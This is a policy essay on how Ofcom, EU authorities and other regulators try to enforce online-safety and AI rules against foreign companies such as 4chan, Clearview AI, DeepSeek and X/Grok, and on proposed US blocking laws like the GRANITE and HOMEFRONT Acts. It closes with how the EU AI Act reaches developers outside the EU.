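Campaigners for a new blocking law point out that Ofcom sent 197 demands to the United States and that its targets publicly refused four. Byrne concludes that the other 193 were "apparently, obeyed", and the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026), a Republican from Ohio, states that almost all the targets quietly complied.

Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated 6 April, confirms the first number. By 26 February, Ofcom had issued 197 information notices to businesses with a recorded address in the United States, none of them through the treaty. But the reply does not include the number of recipients who answered, and a company that ignores an emailed notice has not complied, even if it never refuses publicly. Some companies did fail to comply. The fines Ofcom imposed on two pornography providers in July and September 2026 each included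 £30,000 for failing to respond properly to an information notice.

The figure of 197 also counts notices, not companies, although Byrne has since written of "200-ish American platforms". 4chan alone received two. If four sites refused and one of them refused twice, Byrne's clients account for at least five of the 197. The notices are also requests for information, which a company can answer without deleting a post. Byrne calls them censorship orders because, he argues, a company forced to explain how it handles users' speech will become more cautious about it. That may be so, but nobody has counted how many posts have been removed as a result.

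An answer also would not show that fear of an unenforceable fine had produced it, because many large American companies have offices, staff and bank accounts in Britain, where Ofcom can collect. Some of these companies resist in the British courts instead. In February 2026 Ofcom demanded detailed figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court in London and lost on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). Ten days earlier Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, had told members of Parliament that Meta was engaging with the regulator "despite suing us three times", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). A count of public refusals misses the resistance of companies that dispute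 demands in the regulator's own courts.

The 197 notices show that Ofcom routinely made demands of American businesses and never asked the US government to help.

### What Ofcom has collected

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, appeared before the same committee on 20 October. The political website Guido Fawkes reported that she had admitted that companies had paid only two of eleven fines. It also reported that, of the nine that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three were running unchanged. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the report. Byrne treated the hearing as a surrender.

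*Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee two weeks before the hearing, reported 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Eleven was therefore the number of companies fined, not the number of fines. Two of the companies had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount Ofcom had imposed.

The letter does not divide the non-payers by what they did next. The figures of four and three come from the Guido Fawkes report, which confused fines with companies, and they leave two of the nine unaccounted for. The report's general picture is still plausible, because Ofcom's own announcements describe sites that changed. Fapello's provider blocked British users, and in July 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined it £630,000. In September another pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it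 £730,000.

In the spring, Hoddinott and Storey reported for the radio station LBC that one of six companies had paid, and that Ofcom had recovered £55,000 of more than £3 million in fines. By October Ofcom had more than doubled the total, but the proportion paid was about the same.

Almost all of these companies are outside Britain or hide where they are. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated 18 August, counted nine such companies, which owed £6.1 million for April 2025 to June 2026, before daily penalties. Adding the two providers fined in July and September gives eleven companies and about £7.5 million, which fits the October totals. Griffiths said that Ofcom had started with small, risky services, most of them overseas, and expected larger firms to pay because they have assets in Britain. The record therefore shows how hard it is to collect from small foreign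 sites. It is a poor guide to what would happen if Ofcom fined Meta, although appeals might delay payment, as they have in Ireland.

Byrne also overstates Dawes's supposed surrender. Dawes told the committee that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, there would come a point where "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money." Ofcom had published much the same thing three months earlier in *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026), which explains that recovery abroad can depend on whether a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. It also says that some providers have incorporated in places that require little information from companies, so Ofcom has to hire private specialists to find out whom to pursue.

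British law gives the fines a second weakness. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but only while the site is breaking its duties. Once a site blocks British users, or adds age checks after months of refusing, Ofcom can't have it blocked for leaving the fine unpaid. In the cost model, complying late brings x, the risk of market exclusion, down to zero, and f, the chance of collection, was already near zero, so the fine costs the site almost nothing. Griffiths asked Parliament to consider letting Ofcom seek a block for non-payment alone. He also suggested orders against sites that have withdrawn from Britain but could easily return.

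If the purpose is to keep children in Britain off pornography sites, a site that adds age checks but never pays its fine is a success. Cheshire told the committee that the number of days in court was not the measure of success. But a provider that knows it will never pay a fine has no reason to comply until Ofcom notices it, and Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies.

### Wyoming's bill and the shield-only version

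Byrne published a first draft of a blocking law, which he called the GRANITE Act ("Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion"), in October 2025, five days after Ofcom's first fine. Bills of this kind have what Byrne calls a shield, a provision directing American courts to refuse foreign censorship orders. Some also have a sword, a right to sue the foreign regulator.

Under Wyoming's bill, a foreign regulator that threatened a Wyoming company would owe damages of $1 million or the largest fine it had threatened, whichever was greater. Ofcom's notices mention a maximum fine of at least £18 million, so Byrne calculates that four emails could have cost Ofcom £72 million, which he says is its entire annual budget for online safety. The bill also allowed suits against Wyoming itself if its officials recognised or helped to enforce an order from such a regulator.

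The Wyoming House agreed to introduce the *Wyoming GRANITE Act* by 57 votes to 5 and passed it on 23 February by 46 to 12 (Wyoming Legislature, 2026). The Senate's appropriations committee recommended it by 4 to 1 on 2 March, but the full Senate did not take it up the next day, and it died in the short budget session without losing a vote. A similar bill in West Virginia made no progress.

Wyoming's drafters had filled the bill with exceptions to avoid contradicting federal immunity law, but Byrne thought it might still make a foreign official hesitate. Later state proposals have dropped the right to sue foreign regulators. In July 2026 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted a version that only shields websites from those regulators. Wyoming legislators plan to bring their bill back in that form in 2027, and supporters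 in New Hampshire have pledged to introduce the model there.

### The federal GRANITE Act, clause by clause

Representative Michael Rulli's bill, H.R. 10174, would add section 4106 to the US Code, directly after the SPEECH Act. Its Senate counterpart is S. 5478.

Subsection (a) would bar American courts from recognising or enforcing a foreign judgment, or a "fine, order, or demand" from a foreign court or government, that enforces a foreign censorship law. Because it covers fines and demands, it would apply to regulators such as Ofcom, which the SPEECH Act does not reach. The GRANITE Act relies on its definition of a censorship law instead of the SPEECH Act's tests.

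Subsection (b) would let an American who receives such an order ask a federal court to declare it unenforceable. The order need only have been "served or purportedly served", so a company could sue over an emailed order without conceding that email was a valid way to deliver it. Byrne thinks companies that are not the regulator's main target could sue too, such as an American firm that a British court orders to stop carrying a website's traffic. Nobody could win damages, so the bill doesn't have to deal with seizing a foreign government's property.

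Subsection (c) defines a foreign censorship law in two steps. The law must do at least one of the following:

1. have the main purpose or substantial effect of restricting or punishing expression;
2. target expression because of its content, its viewpoint or who is speaking;
3. compel disclosure that would reasonably discourage expression.

It must also conflict with the First Amendment if an American court were to recognise it.

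The last provision adds an exception to the 1976 immunity law for cases "under section 4106". Without it, a regulator would claim immunity and win, as Ofcom did.

Almost any law about online content meets the first step, so whether the GRANITE Act applies usually depends on the First Amendment test. The Act would not cover an order to remove images of child sexual abuse, which the First Amendment does not protect. It is less clear whether the Act would cover fines for lacking age checks, which was the reason for the largest part of 4chan's fine. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify visitors' ages. That law applies only where more than a third of a site's content is sexual material harmful to children, which may not be true of 4chan. Still, a judge could find that some British age-check fines do not conflict with the First Amendment, and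 the site would then have to rely on the penal rule instead of the Act.

The right to sue might also fail to help websites, because Ofcom has not gone to an American court to collect a fine. If it never does, a judge might decide that there is no live dispute, as happened to Handshoe under the SPEECH Act. Still, a regulator that has imposed a fine and says it will pursue the debt "regardless of where the firm is based" poses a more definite threat than a private claimant who has gone quiet.

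### The HOMEFRONT Act

On 8 September 2026, Davidson introduced a rival bill, the Halting Overseas Mandates from Extraterritorially Reaching Onto National Territory Act (H.R. 10309). Like the GRANITE Act, it would stop American courts from enforcing foreign censorship laws that are inconsistent with the First Amendment, and would let the laws' targets sue the foreign government.

It would also bar American officials from helping to investigate or enforce such a law, and bar the United States from extraditing anyone for breaking it. The ban on help would matter to Ofcom, whose account of debt recovery mentions working with law enforcement agencies abroad to find people and assets. Byrne also cites a recent French attempt to use a legal assistance treaty to serve demands on Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive. The extradition ban would change less, because the extradition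 treaty between Britain and the United States already requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and failing to send a risk assessment to a regulator is not one in America.

| | Wyoming bill (2026) | GRANITE Act | HOMEFRONT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts refuse to enforce | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target can sue the regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damages | $1 million or the threatened fine, if greater | None | None in the sponsor's summary |
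| Officials barred from helping | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |
| Extradition barred | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |
| Position in early December 2026 | Died in the state Senate | Before both houses of Congress | Before the House |

### Who would gain

Supporters argue that a regulator can email a demand at almost no cost, while a small company must pay a lawyer to learn that no American court is likely to enforce it. Many companies will comply instead. A statute would replace legal advice about old cases with a plain rule, and the right to sue would impose some cost on the sender. Byrne hopes that regulators would go back to using treaties, under which American officials can examine each request. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, backs both federal bills.

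This argument depends on what companies believe f to be, since the actual chance of collection is already close to zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forum with nothing in Britain faces the maximum fine of £18 million and guesses that there is a 3% chance of having to pay. The expected cost is £540,000, so the forum will comply if doing so costs £100,000. If it learns that the chance is zero, it will refuse, unless its British users are worth keeping. A forum with a good lawyer already knows this, as 4chan did. The bills' effect therefore depends on how many of the 197 notices frightened companies that had nothing to fear, and nobody knows that number.

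Private claims for damages are the one area where the shield would reduce what can actually be enforced. The penal rule stops American courts from collecting foreign fines, but it does not cover compensation. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who has campaigned for children's safety online, has proposed letting British people sue websites for damages where regulators have failed. An American court might enforce such an award, but the GRANITE Act would forbid it whenever the British law conflicted with the First Amendment. That is a much larger change than blocking fines that no court would have collected.

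None of this helps a company with property abroad. Byrne accepts that global companies would have to consider giving up their foreign offices, data centres and bank accounts to benefit fully from the shield. Few will, because they went abroad for the value of the market. Even executives of a purely American site could be arrested if they travelled to Britain, because an American statute can't cancel a British warrant. Companies in 4chan's position have the most to gain, but their position was already strong.

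### Retaliation and breadth

The most serious objection to letting Americans sue foreign regulators is that sovereign immunity is reciprocal. American agencies regulate foreigners more than any other country's agencies do. They fine foreign banks for breaking sanctions and demand files from foreign auditors. If Americans could sue Ofcom in Washington, Britain could let a British bank sue the US Treasury in London. This would not need a new act of Parliament, because the State Immunity Act 1978 allows the British government to reduce by order the immunity of a state that gives Britain less immunity than Britain gives it.

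Congress took this risk in 2016, when it allowed victims of terrorism to sue Saudi Arabia over the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Obama vetoed the bill, partly because other countries might remove American officials' immunity in return, but Congress overrode the veto. Other countries do not appear to have responded with a general wave of laws against the United States. That is some reassurance for supporters of the GRANITE Act, but few governments wanted to defend Saudi Arabia, and many have online safety laws of their own.

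The GRANITE Act's limit on remedies reduces the danger. A court could only issue a declaration against a regulator, so a government that copied the law exactly would expose the United States only to declarations. Wyoming's damages would have been much more provocative. But a declaration is also a weak deterrent. It would repeat what Contreras told Ofcom in September, although this time Ofcom would have to defend a lawsuit on the merits.

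The other objection is to the bills' breadth. Americans disagree sharply over what the First Amendment protects, and a judge would have to apply it to foreign statutes written with other constitutions in mind. The part of the definition about compelled disclosure could cover inquiries that are mainly about safety or privacy, if a company could show that answering would discourage speech. Byrne welcomes this breadth and expects the definition to protect AI developers as well as websites. He also thinks it would cover laws that restrict speech only incidentally, such as a British public order offence. A foreign regulator could reply that the United States is claiming the right to test every other country's law against its own constitution, although the shield operates only in American courts. Byrne concedes that Britain has a "sovereign right" to block 4chan for people in Britain. He says his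 client has accepted this, and that people could easily get round a block.

Ofcom says that a company serving people in Britain must follow British law, as in other industries, but does not claim it can shut a site down worldwide. Ofcom and its opponents agree that Britain controls what its own internet providers carry, but disagree about whether it may also punish a company that stays in America and lets British people visit its site.

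### Prospects in the next Congress

Both federal bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a House that has a Democratic majority following the November elections.

Democrats might support a federal shield. A Democratic Congress passed the SPEECH Act, which a Democrat sponsored, with little opposition in 2010, and the shield in the GRANITE Act is similar. The GRANITE Act's right to sue would be harder to pass, because the State Department has traditionally resisted new exceptions to immunity and many Democrats want stricter rules for social media at home. The current bills have also become part of the Trump administration's dispute with European regulators, which gives the administration's opponents a reason to hold back that did not exist in 2010. A federal shield without a right to sue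 looks more likely to pass than either current bill, and state shields look more likely still, because a state can tell its own courts what to enforce.

### Tariffs and visas

The president also has tools that do not depend on Congress and that target the regulating state instead of the company. On 21 February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum promising to answer foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies with tariffs and other measures. The memorandum was mainly about taxes on digital services, but in it he also told the US Trade Representative to investigate whether British or EU policies led American companies to undermine free speech or moderate content. In August he threatened new tariffs, and limits on exports of American chips, against countries that kept digital taxes or rules that he thought discriminated against American companies.

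US pressure has so far had different results in different countries. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In July he raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%, citing the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro and court orders against American social media companies, most famously a 2024 ban on X. His administration also imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge behind those orders. But Brazil did not give in, and its Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September. By December Washington had exempted Brazilian beef and coffee from the tariffs and lifted the sanctions on Moraes. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency powers law behind the Brazilian tariffs did not authorise tariffs. Trump can still impose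 tariffs under trade law, but only after an investigation.

Canada's ministers could repeal a tax, and they wanted a trade agreement more than they wanted the tax. Brazil's government could not have ordered its judges to acquit anyone. Ofcom must apply the Online Safety Act but Parliament can change it, so Britain could yield to American pressure less easily than Canada but more easily than Brazil. British ministers kept the act out of the trade deal they made with Washington in May 2025.

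In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a policy of refusing visas to foreigners responsible for censoring Americans. On 23 December, less than three weeks after the European Commission had fined X €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act, the State Department barred five people under the policy. One was Thierry Breton, who as an EU commissioner had warned Musk about the act shortly before Musk interviewed Trump in 2024. The other four ran private organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed and Clare Melford, who are British, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who are German. The administration accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions. European governments called the bans intimidation, and pointed out that elected legislators had passed the Digital Services Act and that it applied only in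 Europe.

Only Ahmed faced an immediate loss, because he lived in the United States as a permanent resident with his American wife and child. He sued on 24 December, arguing that the government was punishing him for his speech. The next day Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in New York, temporarily barred officials from arresting or deporting him. The four who lived abroad had much less chance in court, because American judges rarely review decisions to refuse foreigners entry.

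The bans have not visibly slowed the regulators. The Commission opened a new investigation of X in January 2026. Ofcom fined 4chan £520,000 less than three months after the State Department's announcement, and it imposed most of its other fines even later.

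## AI companies that have ignored foreign regulators

Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition to police forces, has left European fines unpaid since 2022, before 4chan did the same, and owes far more. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that European law did not apply to it. In April 2026 Elon Musk ignored a French summons in an investigation that covers Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. None of these companies invoked a blocking statute, so their cases show how regulators fare when no such statute applies.

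### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview's programs copy photographs of faces from the public internet, including social media. The company converts each face into a biometric code, a set of measurements that identifies a person much as a fingerprint does. A police officer can upload a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and get back matching photographs with links to the pages they came from. By 2024 Clearview's database held more than 30 billion photographs, according to Hunton's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI 30.5 Million Euros* (2024).

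Clearview calls its database a search engine for public pictures and says it helps police find criminals and victims. European regulators object that nobody in the database agreed to be included, and that the GDPR protects biometric data more strictly than ordinary personal data.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete their residents' data. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the order. In September 2024 the Dutch authority, which had still not been able to collect a fine from Locatefamily, announced a fine of €30.5 million against Clearview, with up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. A British fine of £7.5 million brings the total to roughly €100 million. CyberInsider reported that by October 2025 Clearview had paid nothing and had appealed only in Britain.

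Clearview said the Dutch decision is "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor. It could not appeal because it had not filed an objection, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The fine is therefore final in the Netherlands, but the penal rule protects the company's money in New York.

Complying would have been expensive for Clearview, which has argued that it cannot tell from a photograph whether a person is French and so cannot pick out the French faces to delete. It also had no European customers to lose. In the cost model, C was high while f and X were close to zero, so the size of the fines hardly mattered.

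The regulators could act against local customers instead. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview's system, and the Dutch authority warned that any Dutch organisation using it would break the law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*. These measures help keep European police from using Clearview, but American officers can still search Europeans' faces.

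Americans who sued Clearview at home did better than foreign regulators. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets residents claim damages. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling most private companies in the United States access to its database. In 2025, a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the claimants a 23% stake in the company because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. The stake was then valued at about $52 million.

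### The British ruling on jurisdiction

Britain is the only European country where Clearview contested the regulator's authority over it. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the regulator's fine. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), the tribunal reasoned that Clearview served only police and security agencies outside Britain and the EU, along with their contractors, and that data protection law did not cover work for foreign governments.

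On 6 October 2025, three Upper Tribunal judges reversed this in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*. European data protection law covers a foreign company whose processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the law's territory. The judges held that this can include collecting and sorting pictures for customers to search later. They also held that Clearview could not rely on its customers' sovereign immunity. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, immunity covers people who exercise a state's authority as its servants or agents, but not a private company's commercial activities.

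The second point matters beyond face recognition because many AI companies sell to governments. Under this ruling, a developer is not exempt from British data law merely because its customers are foreign security agencies.

The Upper Tribunal's ruling did not make the fine payable, because the judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which had never decided whether Clearview's conduct was unlawful. By then, almost three and a half years had passed since the fine. In December 2025 the judges gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a notice from the ICO, the British data regulator. Even if the regulator ultimately wins the case, it will still have to find Clearview assets that a British court can seize.

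### Holding directors liable

When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it also proposed to pursue the people who run Clearview. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are already liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so, as Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reported. Clearview's managers could answer that they believed the GDPR did not apply to them, and so knew of no violation. Each decision against the company makes that defence harder to maintain.

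In October 2025, noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties to its fines, and Austria punishes some deliberate violations with up to a year in prison. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains that criminal sanctions can fall on executives personally. No charge or personal fine appears to have followed.

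The same penal rule would apply to a fine on a director who lives in New York as to a fine on the company. Extradition is also unlikely, because copying public photographs is not generally a crime in America. A prosecution could still make it risky for a director to visit Europe, since a warrant issued in Vienna can lead to an arrest in any EU country.

A threat of arrest affects the person who decides whether the company obeys, and the company cannot easily compensate that person for it. Fear of travelling may have helped persuade the Australian mining company CRA to settle the uranium case. The threat would probably matter more to the head of a large AI developer, who meets European customers and ministers, than to the head of a small firm that sells only to American police.

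Holding directors personally liable under foreign law is open to a fair objection. A director whose company does no business in Europe may break European law by doing what is lawful at home, and might learn of the charge only at an airport. If many countries imposed such liability, executives would have to follow the strictest law anywhere they might travel. The argument for liability is strongest where the company has deliberately entered the regulating state's market and a regulator has already ordered it to stop.

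### DeepSeek and two Italian authorities

DeepSeek released a chatbot app worldwide in January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) summarises the reply and orders DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

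DeepSeek's legal argument was weak but had some basis. A website does not fall under the GDPR merely because people in Europe can open it, and DeepSeek had no European office and published its privacy policy only in English. But it had put its app in the Italian app stores, which suggests it meant to serve users there. The Garante also objected that DeepSeek stored the data in China, had not properly explained its legal grounds for using it, and had no representative in the EU, a violation Locatefamily had also committed.

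The order did not close the service. The app was gone from the Apple and Google stores, but people who had installed it could still use it, and the website still worked. The Garante then wrote to an association of smaller internet providers, hoping they would help. It could not require them to block the site because, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, Italian law allows blocking for pirated football and illegal betting but not for privacy violations. The Garante told Longo that if it could not block an unlawful service, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

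Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers, had more success. In April 2025 it opened a case because DeepSeek gave users too little warning about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. DeepSeek hired a law firm in Milan, attended a hearing in September and offered binding commitments, which AGCM (2025), as the authority is known, accepted on 16 December. The company agreed to:

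- put permanent warnings in Italian on the registration page and below the chat box;
- add a further warning to answers about sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- translate its terms of use into Italian and show them automatically to visitors from Italy;
- train its models to hallucinate less.

DeepSeek had told one Italian authority that it had no plans to enter the market, but it agreed with another, the AGCM, to produce what the AGCM called the first national version of its site anywhere. Italians could still use the site. On 10 December officials had asked the chatbot in Italian how it was and received a friendly reply. AGCM (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek had added the warnings, and that the French developer Mistral and a service called Nova AI had given commitments of their own.

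The cost of complying probably explains why DeepSeek made commitments to the AGCM but did not satisfy the Garante. Local assets cannot explain it, because DeepSeek had no offices outside China in either case and charged Italians nothing for its chatbot. For the AGCM, adding a few lines of Italian text cost almost nothing, and the commitments ended the case without a fine. To satisfy the Garante, DeepSeek would have had to change where it kept its users' data and justify each use of it. The promise to the AGCM to reduce hallucinations was potentially the most expensive commitment, but DeepSeek was already trying to improve its models, and the AGCM's decision describes methods without setting a target. The authorities also worked differently: the Garante issued its order two days after its first question, while the AGCM negotiated for months.

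Two other cases support this reading. In 2023 the Garante gave OpenAI, which then had no office in the EU, a similar urgent order over ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off Italian users at once and returned four weeks later with an age check at registration and clearer privacy information. It wanted European customers, and the Garante had told it what changes would let it return. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, revised its privacy policy and put the app back in April. DeepSeek had refused to accept the GDPR in Italy, but it was willing to adapt to Korean privacy law once the regulator offered it a way back into the app stores.

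### Grok and the sexualised images

xAI and the social network X belong to the same group, which Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought in February 2026. In late December 2025 X users discovered that they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress them. The results included at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. That figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which extrapolated it from a sample of images. The group's head is Imran Ahmed, one of the five people whom Washington had just barred.

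X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X let only paying subscribers generate images with Grok in replies. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines within the week. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users, and would block such images in countries where they are illegal. The three countries restored access between 21 January and 1 February, after the company promised safeguards.

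The bans are the quickest success in any of these cases, but other pressure arrived at the same time. India had given X a 72-hour ultimatum in early January, Britain opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on the day of the main announcement. The changes were incomplete. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images even when the user said the subject had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In June, an investigation found explicit images of famous women still on Grok's platform (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026).

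#### Britain and the EU

Ofcom could investigate X but decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where people see each other's posts, and it left a gap for chatbots that make images privately for one user. The British government promised that month to close the gap.

Ofcom's researchers then tested X and Grok using their own accounts and devices. They found that some unverified accounts could see pornography, and X changed its system at once. In October Ofcom set aside its questions about child protection but kept investigating illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X faced a far greater threat than 4chan because Ofcom can also ask a court to make advertisers withdraw.

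The European Commission opened its own Grok investigation on 26 January. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One described the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or connected closely enough that the reports should have covered it. The investigation was still unresolved on 3 December.

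Meanwhile X was asking the EU's General Court to annul its €120 million fine from the previous year, which concerned other breaches, including its paid blue checkmarks, much as Meta has fought Ofcom in the British courts. X was also preparing to comply with the rules, and in July 2026 the Commission approved its plan for doing so, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

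#### France and the US government

French prosecutors had been investigating X's algorithms for a year when they widened the case to include sexual deepfakes and suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for interviews on 20 April.

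Three days before the interviews, the US Justice Department refused to help the French investigation of X. In its letter, the department accused France of trying to use criminal law "to regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions" (quoted in Sultan, 2026, *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk’s X*). The department needed no new law to refuse, because the legal assistance treaty between the two countries lets either side reject requests that would harm its essential interests. The HOMEFRONT bill would make refusal mandatory in cases that meet its definition of censorship.

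The letter did not address the French allegation about child abuse images, where free speech arguments are weakest because American law also prohibits such images. The French had combined that allegation with complaints about X's algorithms, which made it easier for Washington to treat the whole investigation as political. The Paris prosecutors said they knew nothing of the letter and stressed their judicial independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026).

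Musk did not attend. In May the case passed to investigating judges, and the prosecutors asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If they ignore a further summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). France could not compel Musk to come, but it could search an office in Paris without American help.

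In September the Justice Department also applied to support X's case in the EU court. It argued that the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). An Irish company provides X in Europe, so the objection can apply only to that company's American owners. American judges had been shocked when foreign governments backed the uranium producers, but the Commission's spokesman simply said it was ready to defend its position.

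Not all American officials supported the company. In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X, alleging that the companies had deliberately kept Grok's safeguards weak to attract users, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), which summarises a Wired report. A judgment in those cases would not depend on a foreign court's cooperation.

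### What the cases have in common

| Company and regulator | Local assets | Local revenue | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview: Italy, Greece, France, Netherlands | None known | None known | Fines of about €96 million and orders to delete data | Paid nothing |
| Clearview: Britain | None known | None | £7.5 million fine | Still contesting jurisdiction |
| DeepSeek: Italian privacy authority | None | Little or none | Order to stop using Italians' data | Removed the app, left the website open |
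| DeepSeek: Italian consumer authority | None | Little or none | Binding commitments, no fine | Complied |
| X and Grok: Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | Small | Some | Grok blocked for up to three weeks | Promised safeguards |
| X: Britain | Office | Advertising and subscriptions | Investigation | Changed its systems, case open |
| X: EU | Irish subsidiary | Advertising and subscriptions | €120 million fine on other grounds, Grok investigation | Contested the fine, agreed a compliance plan |
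| X and Musk: France | Office | Advertising and subscriptions | Search, criminal investigation | Musk missed the summons, case open |

The table fits the cost model reasonably well. Clearview had no offices or customers in Europe and ignored every order there. X had offices and customers and made changes, although it also went to court. But the table contains only three companies, two of them American, and its rows are not independent, because X's January changes responded to several governments at once. DeepSeek's two Italian cases are the most useful comparison because the company, country and year were the same, but the authorities differed in what they asked for and how.

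News outlets are also more likely to cover conflict than a developer that quietly obeys a foreign regulator or keeps a product out of a country to avoid its rules. The table therefore shows that a company with little to lose can refuse to comply for years, but not how often AI companies refuse.

The duties in these cases were also unlike many proposed for advanced AI. The regulators wanted companies to delete data, add warnings or block certain images, and the companies could do much of this for one country without changing the product elsewhere. No regulator here asked a developer to hand over a model for testing or to delay its release. DeepSeek's different responses to its two Italian orders suggest that the burden of complying matters a great deal, so its ready acceptance of a banner is poor evidence that it would accept an inspection.

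## Which AI safety duties a blocking statute could stop

The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties, which none of those regulators tried to enforce. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's internal documents, test its model and order the model off the European market, wherever the developer is based. A hostile home state could interfere with each of these powers in a different way.

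### Whom the AI Act reaches

The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay other parts of it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the rules for these models still apply to any developer that places one on the EU market, wherever it is established. A free product counts if the developer supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

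Every such developer must document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that publish their models' weights under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of a systemic-risk model must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders. Developers of models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

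A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing a model, unless the model is openly licensed and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A resignation would alert the Commission quickly, but it would leave the developer without a guaranteed contact in Europe. The Commission could not fine the representative instead, because this part of the Act only lets it fine developers.

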